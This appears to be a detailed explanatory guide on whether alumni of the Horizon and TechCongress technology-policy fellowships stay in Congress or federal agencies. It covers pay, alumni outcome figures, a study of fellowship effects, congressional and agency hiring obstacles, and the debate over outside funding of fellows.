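# After a Horizon or TechCongress fellowship: staying in government or leaving

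## The two fellowships and what is known about their alumni

The Horizon Fellowship and TechCongress are American programmes that place people with technical expertise in technology policy work in Washington, DC, usually for about a year. Fellows have included engineers, data scientists, doctors, lawyers and historians, and neither programme requires earlier experience in government. A nonprofit pays fellows while they work full time in a congressional office or committee. Horizon fellows can also work in a federal agency or a think tank. The pay stops on a fixed date, so fellows need another job by then. Some move onto the regular payroll of Congress or an agency, which TechCongress calls converting. Others join think tanks, go to companies or return to research.

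Both programmes are small. TechCongress launched in late 2015, sent its first two fellows to Congress in 2016 and had placed 130 by December 2025. Horizon has placed fellows since 2022. It had made more than 80 placements by January 2026 and had another 35 fellows in training, according to its job notice *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (Horizon Institute for Public Service, 2026). Any percentage of alumni therefore describes at most a couple of hundred people, and for Horizon fewer than a hundred.

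### Terms and pay

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonpartisan nonprofit, runs the Horizon Fellowship. Applicants choose a track in the executive branch, Congress or think tanks, but junior fellows can go only to think tanks. Horizon pays the salary and benefits, and the host office directs and supervises the work. Horizon's announcement for the 2027 cohort, which Binghamton University reposted as *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), lists past hosts including the Departments of Commerce and State, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

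TechCongress places fellows only in Congress, either in a personal office (the staff of one senator or representative) or on a committee's staff, which the majority and minority parties hire separately. According to TechCongress' *About Us*, the organisation has placed equal numbers with Democrats and Republicans in recent years, takes no money from companies and lets no single funder supply more than a quarter of its budget.

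The terms for 2027 are as follows.

| Level | Experience | Length | Pay (annual rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon junior fellow | Typically under 3 years, no PhD | 6 months | $78,000 |
| Horizon fellow | Typically 3 years or more, or a PhD | 12 months, with a possible second term | $130,000 |
| Horizon senior fellow | Typically 12 years or more | 12 months, with a possible second term | $190,000 or more |
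| TechCongress fellow | 2 to 6 years | January to October, plus an optional two weeks | $78,000 |
| TechCongress senior fellow | 8 years or more | January to December, plus an optional month | $100,600 |

Fellows on terms shorter than a year earn less in total than the annual rates suggest. A Horizon junior fellow earns about $39,000 over six months. An early-career TechCongress fellow receives $6,500 a month, or $65,000 over ten months, according to TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*. Horizon adds a $17,000 stipend in place of benefits, while TechCongress reimburses up to $425 a month of health insurance. For someone with four years' experience, Horizon's package is worth about three-quarters more per year than TechCongress'. Horizon recently widened the difference by offering fellows $113,000 for the 2026 cohort. Both programmes help with the cost of moving to Washington,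 and TechCongress adds smaller sums for a first month's housing, travel and work clothes.

TechCongress sometimes describes its senior and early-career fellowships as lasting 13 and 11 months, and sometimes as lasting 12 and 10. The optional extension accounts for most of the difference. A senior fellow can draw the stipend through the following January, and an early-career fellow until mid-November, or ten and a half months, which rounds up to 11.

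A TechCongress fellow also spends only part of the stipend period in the host office, because orientation takes the first three weeks and the search for an office takes at least three more. For the 2026 cohort, the search ran through February and March (TechCongress, 2026). An early-career fellow who joins an office at the end of March has seven months there before the stipend ends in October. Horizon puts these stages before the paid term. Its fellows train remotely and part time from January to March, look for a host in April and May, and are paid once they start work, typically in the summer.

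David Shorr, a consultant who evaluated TechCongress in its third year, interviewed ten fellows and seven of their supervisors for *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018). Both groups described fellows taking on real responsibility within the first month or two. But when he raised the idea of a longer fellowship, people talked about fellows "hitting stride" after a year. If that is right, the funding ends at about the time the fellow becomes most useful to the office. This is awkward for the fellow, but it also gives the office a decent reason to hire them.

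### Help with finding the next job

TechCongress tells applicants that it wants its fellows to stay in Congress. Halfway through the year it brings each cohort together to discuss the job search, including how to stay on Capitol Hill or apply to executive agencies. Most recently it also ran three workshops on the subject, according to its *Application & Fellowship Resources*. A career coach offers each fellow up to three sessions on plans, resumes and cover letters. There is also a Slack channel for open positions and a public newsletter of policy jobs for technologists. In its recruitment notice, TechCongress (2026) offers senior fellows their extra month as time to write about the fellowship and look for work.

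The average federal agency takes 98 days to fill a job, more than twice as long as a typical private employer, according to figures from the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service cited in *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025). At that pace, an early-career fellow who wants an agency job to begin when the stipend ends in October needs the agency to start hiring by late July, only a month or two after the mid-year meeting.

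Horizon relies more on individual contacts to help its fellows. It matches them one to one with experienced policy practitioners as mentors and with outside career coaches. Each fellow also gets $3,000 for professional development and joins a network of more than 100 current and former fellows. Separately from the fellowship, Horizon runs advising and headhunting services for people who want technology policy jobs.

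Horizon's 2027 terms list no extra weeks for job hunting, but a fellow who renews for a second term has much longer to look for a job. That fellow can wait out a hiring freeze or an election, which a TechCongress fellow cannot do. Horizon does not promise renewal, so it would be unwise to plan around it.

### What TechCongress reports about its alumni

TechCongress has published two seemingly incompatible figures on where its fellows go. In its answers to applicants, it says that roughly a third stay in government, a third go to civil society organisations or think tanks, and a third return to industry in more policy-oriented roles than before. On its *About Us* page, it says that over two-thirds "stay in the public sector". If "public sector" means government, as it usually does, one of the two figures is wrong by a factor of two.

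The most likely explanation is a loose definition. In a June 2025 post, TechCongress (2025) wrote that two-thirds of its alumni work in "the public sector and social impact spaces". The third in government and the third in civil society and think tanks add up to two-thirds. TechCongress does not state this sum, and the shares may have changed over time. But the arithmetic fits, and one-third is the better starting estimate of a prospective fellow's chance of staying in government.

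TechCongress gives no date for the one-third figure. The same set of answers lists 95 fellows, but the organisation had counted 123 by June 2025, so the breakdown may leave out the most recent classes.

It is also unclear at what point in their careers TechCongress counts its alumni. The June 2025 post profiled Victoria Houed, who served in House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's office as a 2020 fellow. Houed then went to Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation, and later became director of AI policy and strategy in the Commerce Department's Office of the Under Secretary for Economic Affairs. When the post was published, Houed was working on ways for people to apply for government benefits by text message. A survey would have counted Houed in civil society in the first year after the fellowship and in government a few years later.

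The count of conversions is more reliable because it records a specific event. In June 2025 TechCongress (2025) reported that 30 of its 123 fellows had converted to full-time congressional staff. That December, TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* added five people from the 2025 class, bringing the total to 35 out of 130, or 27 per cent. The 2025 class had 14 fellows, so its rate was 36 per cent, but one more or one fewer hire would change that rate by seven points.

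The 35 alumni whom TechCongress described in December as "serving as staffers" almost certainly do not all still work in Congress. TechCongress took its June figure of 30 people who "have converted" and added five new ones without subtracting anyone. The 35 could be a count of current staff only if everyone who had left from the earlier 30 had been replaced, and the earliest of those conversions date from 2018 or before, when Shorr recorded one in Senator Ron Wyden's office and one in Senator Brian Schatz's. The 27 per cent is best read as the share of fellows who *ever* took a staff job in Congress. The share who work there today must be lower, but TechCongress has not said by how much.

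The denominator is also slightly uncertain. TechCongress starts its classes in January, so no new class began between June and December 2025, yet its count of fellows rose by seven. Using the lower count would raise the conversion rate only from 27 to 28 per cent.

If 27 per cent of fellows convert to congressional staff and a third stay in government of any kind, only about 6 per cent would have gone to executive agencies, which seems low for a programme that coaches its fellows on agency applications. It seems more likely that the one-third is the share in government at a particular time, after some of the converts had left Congress.

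### What Horizon reports about its alumni

Horizon reports a much higher figure. In its 2027 announcement, it states that over 90 per cent of alumni moved into full-time roles "in policy and government" after the fellowship. Its examples are the Departments of State and War and a national security commission on biotechnology that Congress created to advise it.

All three examples are in government, but the 90 per cent covers alumni working anywhere in "policy", which includes think tanks and advocacy groups and could include a technology company's policy team. Horizon also places many fellows in think tanks, and one of these fellows who was then hired by a think tank would count towards the 90 per cent without ever having worked for the government. The figure therefore doesn't show how many alumni work in government, or how long anyone stayed.

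For the same reason, the figure does not show that Horizon's alumni remain in public service more often than TechCongress's. TechCongress says that the third of its fellows who go to industry also take policy-oriented roles, so under a definition as broad as Horizon's it could claim close to 100 per cent.

Horizon did once use that number. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, its announcement for the previous cohort, included the claim of more than 90 per cent but also said that 100 per cent of alumni had gone on to full-time policy and public service positions *or to graduate programmes*, such as the Pardee RAND Graduate School, which trains policy researchers. Both claims can be true if fewer than one in ten alumni went back to study. The 2027 announcement keeps only the 90 per cent claim, perhaps because an alumnus has since gone somewhere that fits neither category, or perhaps because Horizon shortened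 the text. In its January 2026 job notice, Horizon said more vaguely that "a large majority" of alumni stay in policy and public service careers.

Horizon's materials also give a 100 per cent "placement rate" (for 2027, a "nearly 100%" matching rate), which is the share of selected fellows who find a host office at the start of the fellowship. It does not measure what fellows do after the fellowship ends.

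### A study of four other fellowships

None of these figures measures the effect of the fellowships. People who apply to spend a year in Congress presumably already want to work in government, and some would have found a way in without a fellowship. Measuring the effect would require comparing fellows with similar people who did not get a fellowship.

Elizabeth Linos, Brenda Sciepura and Alec Wall of the People Lab, a research group at Harvard Kennedy School, compared fellows with finalists in four other programmes. Foster America places fellows in child welfare agencies, Govern For America recruits for state governments, and the Public Rights Project places lawyers in state and local government. The fourth was the Presidential Management Fellows Program, a federal scheme for people with advanced degrees, which President Trump ordered closed in February 2025. The finalists were applicants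 who reached the last stage of selection but did not become fellows because they received no offer or were never placed.

The data cover 2,141 people in 17 cohorts. Linos and colleagues took their job and education histories from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles public professional profiles, and could follow each person from up to ten years before the application to up to nine years after. This gave them 31,153 observations, each covering one person in one year.

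Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels:

effect = (fellows after − fellows before) − (finalists after − finalists before)

where each term is the share of the group with a government job. To take invented numbers, suppose that 20 per cent of both groups worked in government before applying, and that afterwards the share rose to 70 per cent among fellows and 40 per cent among finalists. The fellows gained 50 points and the finalists 20, so the estimated effect is 30 points. The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as fellows having been keener on government from the start. What it requires is that, without the fellowship, the fellows' share would have moved in parallel with the finalists'.

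The actual estimate was also 30 percentage points, for the year immediately after the fellowship. The gap then narrowed but remained statistically significant for at least eight years after the fellowship began. Fellows and finalists were about equally likely to be employed or in graduate school, so the fellowships seem to have changed where people worked, not whether they worked. Finalists were more likely than fellows to work in education or academia (by 12 points), in professional services such as consulting and law (7 points), and elsewhere in the private sector (6 points).

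Rejection was far from the end of a government career. Among the finalists, 57 per cent also worked in government at some point in the years after the fellowship period. (One cannot add the 30 points to the 57 per cent to get a figure for fellows: the first is a gap in a single year, while the second counts anyone who held a government job in any of several years.)

The way the groups formed weakens the comparison. Programmes pick the finalists they think most promising, and a finalist may go unplaced because a company made a better offer. These differences appear around the time of application, so comparing people with their own past does not fully remove them. Some of the 30-point gap may therefore reflect who got in rather than the effect of the fellowship. A gap that lasts eight years is harder to explain this way, although The People Lab does not settle what causes it.

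The effect probably runs in the same direction for Horizon and TechCongress fellows, because a year inside an institution gives a person contacts, a track record and knowledge of how hiring works, whichever programme pays for it. Its size is much less certain. Fellows in the four programmes studied worked in government positions alongside career civil servants, and in some cases the agency could hire them directly at the end. A TechCongress fellow receives a stipend from a nonprofit and needs an office to find the money for a salary in order to stay. A Horizon fellow at a think tank does not work inside government. Technologists may also have better-paid alternatives than the child welfare specialists and public-interest lawyers in the study. These differences all suggest a smaller effect. However, congressional offices do not use civil service procedures, so a fellow whom the office already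 knows may have an easier route in than an outsider applying to an agency.

The outcome measure also differs. Linos and colleagues counted any job in federal, state or local government, but not jobs at think tanks or universities. The comparable figure for TechCongress is its one-third in government, and Horizon has published no such figure. Even the TechCongress figure has no comparison group, since no one has reported how many of its unsuccessful finalists ended up in government anyway.

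That gap would be fairly easy to fill. TechCongress puts applicants through two rounds of interviews, and Horizon uses interviews, reference checks and a paid work test, so both should have records of applicants who narrowly missed selection. Comparing them with fellows would give imprecise estimates because the samples are so small, but it would address whether the fellowship changed where its alumni ended up, which the published percentages do not.

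## Taking a permanent job in Congress

The main obstacle to moving from a fellowship to a permanent job in a congressional office is the office's budget. A fellow costs the office almost nothing because the fellowship programme pays the salary, but the office has to pay a permanent employee from its own limited funds. It can therefore lack the money to hire even a fellow it considers excellent when the stipend ends, and the fellow often has to wait for someone else to leave.

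Each senator, representative and committee hires its own staff, without a central personnel department. House members also face a cap on how many staff they may employ, which *Congressional Brain Drain*, by Furnas and LaPira, recommended abolishing. Many offices never advertise their vacancies and instead promote from within or hire people they know, according to *Congressional staffing*, a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. This puts outsiders at a disadvantage but helps fellows, who already work in Congress. A fellow whose host office has no vacancy can also try other offices.

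TechCongress originally hoped that congressional offices would create new technical posts once they had seen good technical staffing, according to Shorr's 2018 evaluation, *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*. In *Professionalizing & Enriching the Congressional Internship and Fellowship Experience* (2021), the organisation's founder, Travis Moore, estimated that fewer than 20 of nearly 3,500 legislative staff had a background in technology. As a House staffer, Moore had once needed help with a cybersecurity vote, found nobody in Congress to ask, and consulted a technology company's lobbyist instead.

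Fellows and supervisors told Shorr that fellows were especially useful in meetings with lobbyists and other visitors, where they could tell whether a technical claim was true. Only two months into the fellowship, one fellow took over a departing colleague's duties until the office found a replacement. However, seven of the ten decisions to host a fellow depended mainly on the member's committee assignments, so an office may lose interest in technology if the member changes committee.

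### The five fellows hired in 2025

TechCongress reported that five of the 14 fellows in its 2025 class took staff jobs, and named them. The table lists them with their host offices, which come from *Where They're Serving*, TechCongress' list of that year's placements.

| Fellow | Host office | Hired by | Title | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connor Sandagata | Sen. Mike Rounds (R) | Sen. Cynthia Lummis (R) | Policy Advisor | AI, technology, innovation, export controls, data centre permits |
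| Dhruv Kathuria | Rep. Jan Schakowsky (D) | Same office | Legislative Assistant | Labour and trade, commerce and manufacturing, consumer protection, telecoms, emerging technology |
| Joshua Chavez | Rep. John McGuire (R) | Same office | Legislative Assistant | Defence technology, cybersecurity, telecoms, trade |
| Ilona Bodnar | Senate Homeland Security Committee, minority | Same committee | Technical Policy Advisor | Emerging technology, technology procurement, cybersecurity |
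| Rahul Hebbar | House Foreign Affairs Committee, majority | Same committee | Professional Staff Member | Export controls, technology standards, internet freedom |

The type of host made little difference. Three of the eight fellows in personal offices took permanent jobs, as did two of the six on committees. Three of the seven who worked for Republicans did so, compared with two of the seven who worked for Democrats. These numbers are far too small for a fellow to choose a host on this basis.

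Fellows can take a job in a different office from the one that hosted them, as Sandagata did. Lummis already had a TechCongress fellow, Matt Burtell, working on AI and competition policy, but hired Sandagata, who had been a fellow in another Republican senator's office. Burtell may have had other plans.

The five jobs only partly support the 2018 theory. Legislative assistant is a standard job in a personal office, and TechCongress does not say whether any of the five offices created a new post. Kathuria's work also changed when he went from fellow to legislative assistant. He had covered consumer privacy, data security, autonomous vehicles, digital trade and AI in healthcare, and he took on labour and manufacturing as well.

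Even a successful fellowship might not lead to a job, because an office that can get a new technologist free every year has less need to pay for one. After hosting Sandagata, Rounds took another fellow to work on AI, Kent Keil, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* for the 2026 class. But this cannot be the full explanation, because Wyden, Schatz and the House Foreign Affairs Committee have all hired a fellow and also hosted one in 2026.

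### Personal offices and committees

Staff in a personal office usually handle AI alongside several other subjects. Committee staff hold more of the technical knowledge. According to Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, they prepare briefings for the committee's members, whose own staff then adapt them to each member's priorities. Personal offices also answer to constituents, so a legislative assistant may spend part of the week on letters and meetings unrelated to technology.

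A committee is therefore generally the better choice for a technologist who wants to keep working on technology. 80,000 Hours says the same for one who wants influence, because committees do most of the drafting and negotiating of bills. Its interviewees described individual staffers on appropriations committees, which set agency budgets, changing an agency's budget by around $100 million or more. The guide drew on conversations with only four people, so these examples show what can happen but may not be typical. Committees have few junior posts, so they are harder to enter without a fellowship.

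Senate personal offices tend to be larger than House ones, so each staffer can specialise more. A senator's six-year term also gives staff more job security than a representative's two-year term.

In October 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was recruiting an AI fellow for the Congress that begins in January 2027, in addition to the legislative staffer who already handles the subject. Irwin reported that Moran appeared to be the first House member to directly recruit someone for their personal staff to work only on AI, although others may follow. Moran does not sit on the committees most relevant to major AI bills, so he has less access to their experts.

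This is mixed evidence for the 2018 theory. An office has decided that AI deserves a dedicated person, but that came ten years after the first TechCongress fellows arrived, and no fellow is known to have prompted it. Anyone interested in Moran's post should ask how long it lasts and who pays for it, since a "fellow" position can be temporary.

### Chris Soghoian in Senator Wyden's office

One fellow who stayed longer is Chris Soghoian, a 2017 TechCongress fellow who remained with Senator Ron Wyden. He already had policy experience. In 2009 and 2010 he was the first in-house technologist in the privacy division of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency. He worked there on investigations of Facebook, Twitter, MySpace and Netflix, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) page *News & Commentary written by Chris Soghoian*. He then completed a doctorate on how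 companies help the police monitor their customers. From 2012 to 2016 he was principal technologist in the ACLU's speech and privacy project, where he helped expose the government's use of devices that track mobile phones.

Soghoian, who had spoken to reporters almost every day at the ACLU, wrote in *Meet the Fellows* that in Congress he would no longer have "an independent, public voice" and would instead support a senator's goals. Taking a permanent job extends this loss from the year of a fellowship to as long as the job lasts. The loss matters most to researchers, who may need publications under their own names to get their next job.

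Soghoian had joined Wyden's permanent staff by the 2018 evaluation, and became Senior Technologist and Senior Advisor for Privacy & Cybersecurity. He is probably still there, but the latest public description of his role is undated.

Compared with a fellowship, a permanent job mainly offers more time. Seven of the ten fellows Shorr interviewed had worked on letters to agencies or companies, which are fairly easy to learn to write. Only two had worked on bills, which take much longer. Even with a letter, staff may have to follow up for months before an agency acts, and the fellow may have left by then.

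Wyden's office has kept up this kind of pressure in Soghoian's field. In June 2026, the federal firearms bureau cancelled a contract for commercial data on the locations of people's phones after questions from Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Michael Cloud, Wyden's office announced in *Wyden, Cloud Secure Major Privacy Victory* (2026). In October, Wyden urged federal agencies to adopt Encrypted Client Hello, which stops eavesdroppers from seeing which website a person is connecting to. It would protect people such as whistleblowers and users of crisis hotlines, Starks reported in *Wyden seeks adoption of encryption tech at hundreds of federal agencies* (2026). Senators rarely give their staff public credit, so Soghoian's part in either effort is hard to establish.

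Most fellows probably won't have a career like Soghoian's. He had already spent eight years in Washington when he came to Congress, and he found a senator who already cared about surveillance and has kept his seat ever since.

### Pay and turnover

80,000 Hours' averages for congressional pay date from 2013. US consumer prices have risen by roughly 40 per cent since then, so the table raises the averages by that much to put them in today's money. The adjusted figures are not current salaries.

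| Job | House, 2013 | House, adjusted | Senate, 2013 | Senate, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative assistant | $48,395 | $68,000 | $65,043 | $91,000 |
| Legislative director | $79,804 | $112,000 | $128,555 | $180,000 |
| Committee professional staff member | $92,189 | $129,000 | $102,714 | $144,000 |

The 2013 figures don't list policy advisers separately. In a personal office, a policy adviser probably earns more than a legislative assistant but less than the legislative director, who runs the office's policy work.

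By these estimates, an early-career TechCongress fellow paid at an annual rate of $78,000 would take a cut of about $10,000 to become a House legislative assistant. A Horizon fellow on $130,000 would lose nearly half their pay in the same job, but almost nothing in a professional staff job on a House committee. Federal health insurance and retirement benefits would make up some of the difference.

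The estimates could be too high or too low. Furnas and LaPira found that the money for staff in House members' offices fell by 10 per cent between 2013 and 2017, but the House raised office budgets by about a fifth in 2022. Both chambers publish what they pay individual staff, so a fellow with an offer can look up what the office paid the last person in the job instead of relying on averages.

Horizon's executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that Horizon did not want to pay so much that it attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. Most fellows then had a base salary of $105,000. The increase to $130,000 since then is larger than inflation, and must make a junior job in the House less attractive to fellows.

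Low pay is one reason staff leave. Furnas and LaPira surveyed nearly 800 congressional staff in 2017 and 2019, and reported an average tenure of 3.1 years. About 43 per cent planned to leave by the end of the two-year Congress then in session, and about 65 per cent within five years, though not everyone who plans to leave does so. More than 65 per cent worked at least 50 hours a week. The surveys predate the pandemic and the House's budget increase, so turnover may have changed since.

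High turnover helps fellows get hired because it creates vacancies throughout the year. It also means that a fellow who takes a permanent job will probably have to look for work again within a few years, and possibly much sooner if the member leaves Congress.

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. The party in power hires most committee staff, so many Republican committee staffers will lose their jobs and Democrats will be hiring. Party affiliation matters in hiring as well as technical qualifications. Staff generally build their careers within one party, and 80,000 Hours lists willingness to join a party among the requirements.

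Of the two committee hires of 2025, Bodnar had been a fellow with the Democratic minority on the Senate Homeland Security Committee, and Hebbar with the Republican majority on House Foreign Affairs. If each is still with the same party's staff, Bodnar's team will gain posts in January and Hebbar's will lose them, regardless of how well either did their job.

A personal office stays with its member when the majority changes, but it closes when the member leaves. Schakowsky and Lummis both announced in 2025 that they would not run again. Lummis did so in December, the same month TechCongress announced that Sandagata had joined her staff. Kathuria and Sandagata will therefore need new jobs by January 2027 if they have not already moved. At least two of the year's five conversions were to jobs due to end in little more than a year.

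The timing is awkward for the 2026 class. TechCongress reported that Rae Moar and Yalini Prabhakaran worked for the Democratic minorities on the House Oversight and Judiciary committees. Those minorities are about to become majorities, with many more jobs to fill. But Moar and Prabhakaran were early-career fellows, whose stipends end by mid-November. Unless they had found work by then, they faced around two months without pay before the new majority took over. Senior fellows can extend by a month, which covers the busiest period of hiring. Early-career fellows in an election year would be wise to save for this gap and to talk to committee staff directors well before the vote.

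### The dispute over outside funding

Conversion to permanent jobs also matters to the debate over whether outside groups should pay people who work in Congress at all. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had one. A fellow with Senator Richard Blumenthal had come straight from OpenAI, according to Lazzaro's (2023) summary of the report for Fortune, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Critics saw a conflict of interest and feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards AI's long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain companies now.

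Open Philanthropy incubated the Horizon Fellowship and gave nearly $3 million for its first class. It also committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had run the fellowship independently from the start, that Horizon takes no policy positions, and that fellows and their hosts decide what to work on. Horizon also refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policies. Zwetsloot said that some fellows from AI companies were quite critical of their former employers.

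This is a good answer to the charge that donors tell fellows what to do, but it is less convincing on how funding affects who becomes a fellow. A donor who wants Congress to take AI risk more seriously does not need to instruct anyone if paying for more AI specialists brings in people who already hold that view. But the host office interviews the fellow, supervises the work and can ignore the advice.

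In November 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* renewed the criticism. By then Horizon had placed fellows with nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. The article added that Horizon's influence can outlast the fellowship, citing two fellows who had worked on technology export controls and then received offers to stay in government. Horizon replied that its fellows and donors span the ideological spectrum. A source close to the organisation said that some fellows were sceptical of export controls, and some had published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

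A permanent job largely settles Stretton's objection, because the office then pays the fellow from public funds and they no longer depend on Horizon for a salary. The objection that influence persists remains, and is if anything stronger, since an adviser who stays for five years can do more than one who leaves after ten months. Zwetsloot regards permanent hiring as success. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the government needs this expertise "in-house, permanently". The disagreement depends on whether these fellows give different advice from the people offices would otherwise have hired, which nobody seems to have measured.

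More disclosure would help in the meantime. In his 2021 testimony, Moore proposed a public register of everyone working in Congress on outside money, showing where they work, how much they receive, who originally provided the funds and any organisation that passed them on. Someone reading a new AI bill could then check whether an outside-funded fellow worked for its sponsor. The register would not cover fellows who had since become permanent staff, unless Congress kept the old entries available.

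### Who should stay

80,000 Hours says a permanent job in Congress suits people who like building alliances, can work under pressure and do not mind an uncertain career. Power in Congress is spread among many offices, so staffers have to persuade people who have no obligation to help. They also have to compromise, including by developing policies they think are bad. 80,000 Hours suggests that staffers choose a member whose general outlook they share, so that this happens less often.

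Fellows can judge most of this better than other applicants because they have already spent months doing the work. A fellow who has hated the interruptions and late nights is unlikely to enjoy them more in a permanent job that pays less. Fellows who dislike Congress may still like other policy work. Federal agencies usually offer narrower portfolios and more regular hours, and think tanks leave more time for research.

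For fellows who want to stay, the choice of supervisor may matter more than having AI in the job title. It is much easier to take on a new subject after joining an office, especially when colleagues leave so often, than to get hired. A tax or telecoms job under a supportive legislative director could be a better start than an AI job under a bad one. But a machine learning specialist who spends three years on farm subsidies will lose much of the technical knowledge that made them unusual.

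80,000 Hours thinks most people should aim for the executive branch in the long run, because it has more senior jobs with a large influence on policy. It recommends Congress mainly as a place to start, particularly for people without a graduate degree. For people with a graduate degree, it preferred the Presidential Management Fellows Program to most congressional jobs, but that program has since closed. This makes a congressional staff job more attractive than 80,000 Hours suggests, especially on a committee that oversees the agency where the fellow eventually hopes to work.

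## Taking a permanent job in a federal agency

A congressional office that wants to keep a fellow mainly needs the money for a salary. A federal agency also needs a vacant position, permission to fill it and a hiring authority, the legal rule that allows it to appoint a particular person. A fellowship requires none of these three, so a fellow can have an excellent year at an agency that cannot hire them permanently.

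### How a nonprofit can pay someone to work in an agency

Federal law generally forbids people from taking an outside salary for government work. One exception is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA), which lets agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments, nonprofits and similar organisations. Horizon does not name the legal mechanism it uses in its 2027 announcement, and placements may differ. But the IPA suits an arrangement in which a nonprofit pays the fellow and an agency supervises them.

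The borrowed person either takes a temporary federal appointment or remains an employee of the home organisation "on detail". Most are detailees, according to the *IPA Agency and Candidate Guidebook* (Partnership for Public Service, 2024). The agency can pay all, some or none of the salary, and doesn't need a vacant position or a public advertisement. An assignment can last two years, with an extension of up to two more, which leaves enough time for a second Horizon term. Either side can end the assignment at any time.

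Detailees count as federal employees only for some purposes. Under the statute (GovInfo), they must obey federal conflict-of-interest laws and the limits on political activity. They do not get federal health insurance or a federal pension. They can lead a project, but they cannot approve policies or grants, or rate a federal employee's performance. Their year on detail also does not make them eligible for vacancies open only to current federal employees.

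The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, also discourages agencies from using these assignments as a route to a job. It tells them in *Intergovernment Personnel Act* that they "should not offer permanent appointments" to people on assignment, and that the programme is not for changing careers. This fits poorly with a fellowship meant to launch careers in public service. OPM assumes that people on assignment have a job to go back to, but a Horizon fellow's pay stops when the fellowship ends. Fellows still appear free under the guidance to apply for an advertised job, but it would be wise to ask the agency's personnel office about this before accepting a placement, rather than rely on a supervisor's promise.

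People must also have worked for the home organisation for at least 90 days before an assignment begins. Brian O'Neil, a Horizon fellow who had worked at several biotech startups before taking a master's degree in biological threats, was to start at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, and then move to the executive branch, according to Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O'Neil ('25) Enters the Policy World*. The 90-day rule may explain this order, but so could a wait for a security clearance.

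### Permission to hire since 2025

President Trump froze federal civilian hiring on 20 January 2025. That October he replaced the freeze with an executive order, *Ensuring Continued Accountability in Federal Hiring* (White House, 2025), which Government Executive (2025) described as effectively extending the freeze indefinitely. A committee that includes the agency's deputy head and chief of staff must now approve each vacancy. Agency leaders should also take part in choosing the candidate, according to *Guidance on Executive Order 14356* (2025), from OPM and the White House budget office (OMB). A supervisor who wants to hire a fellow may therefore be overruled by someone who has never met the fellow.

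The order exempts jobs related to national security, immigration enforcement and public safety, and a department head can approve any other hire individually. A fellow working on AI and weapons at the Department of War should therefore face fewer obstacles than one working on AI and employment at the Department of Labor.

Agencies must also plan their hiring a year at a time. *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans* (2026), by OPM's director, Scott Kupor, set a deadline of 30 September for plans covering the fiscal year that begins in October 2026. If the deadline stays the same each year, the agency would ideally include a job for a fellow who works from July 2027 to July 2028 in the plan due in September 2027, when the fellow has been in the office for only three months. Agencies can amend their plans later, but a fellow who first asks about a job in spring may be too late.

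A fellow who gets hired can still lose the job. The government lost more than 300,000 employees in 2025, according to *OPM seeks early-career talent for 'Tech Force' federal hiring initiative* (Federal News Network, 2025). More than 19,500 of them worked in technology (*OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*, Nextgov/FCW, 2026). Agencies dismissed probationary employees en masse, many of them less than a year into their jobs. A fellow who converts to a permanent job is also on probation, because time on detail does not count as federal employment. Agencies also withdrew job offers from students whose cybersecurity scholarships required them to work for the government, so it is safer for fellows not to turn down other work until they have a firm start date.

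The closure of the Presidential Management Fellows Program removed another route to a permanent federal job, since its fellows held federal positions that could lead directly to one. In its *Congressional Letter*, the Presidential Management Alumni Association asked Congress to write the programme into law, which would stop a president from closing it by order alone.

The administration has since begun recruiting technologists again. In December 2025, OPM launched the US Tech Force to hire software engineers, data scientists and AI specialists for two years. OPM has named 29 partner companies, including Nvidia and OpenAI. It aimed to hire 1,000 people by the end of March 2026, but had hired only about 300 by August. Kupor has also told agencies to reserve positions and money for technology staff, and to make at least a third of their outside hires early-career workers. The early-career target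 should help fellows who have recently graduated. However, Kupor wants agencies to put new jobs outside Washington where they can, and nearly all of a fellow's contacts are likely to be in the city.

### The routes into an agency job

| Route | Speed | Duration | Job protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | Usually slowest | Usually permanent | Strongest, after a probationary period |
| Direct hire | Usually faster | Permanent or fixed-term | Depends on the appointment |
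| Excepted service or term appointment | Varies, often faster | Often one to four years | Usually weaker; a term job ends on its end date |
| Political appointment | Can be very fast | At most until the administration ends, unless the next one keeps the person | Almost none |

In open competition, the agency advertises the job, assesses applicants and gives preference to military veterans. Even a supportive supervisor may be unable to choose a former fellow. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, according to OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. Kupor wants at least 60 per cent of outside hires in the competitive service to come from shared lists of candidates whom OPM or another agency has already assessed. A fellow should therefore apply to join the relevant list as well as impress the host office.

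A permanent job also protects policy staff less than it used to. In January 2025 Trump ordered a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, for career employees who influence policy, so that agencies could dismiss them more easily. The category could include many of the jobs that fellows want.

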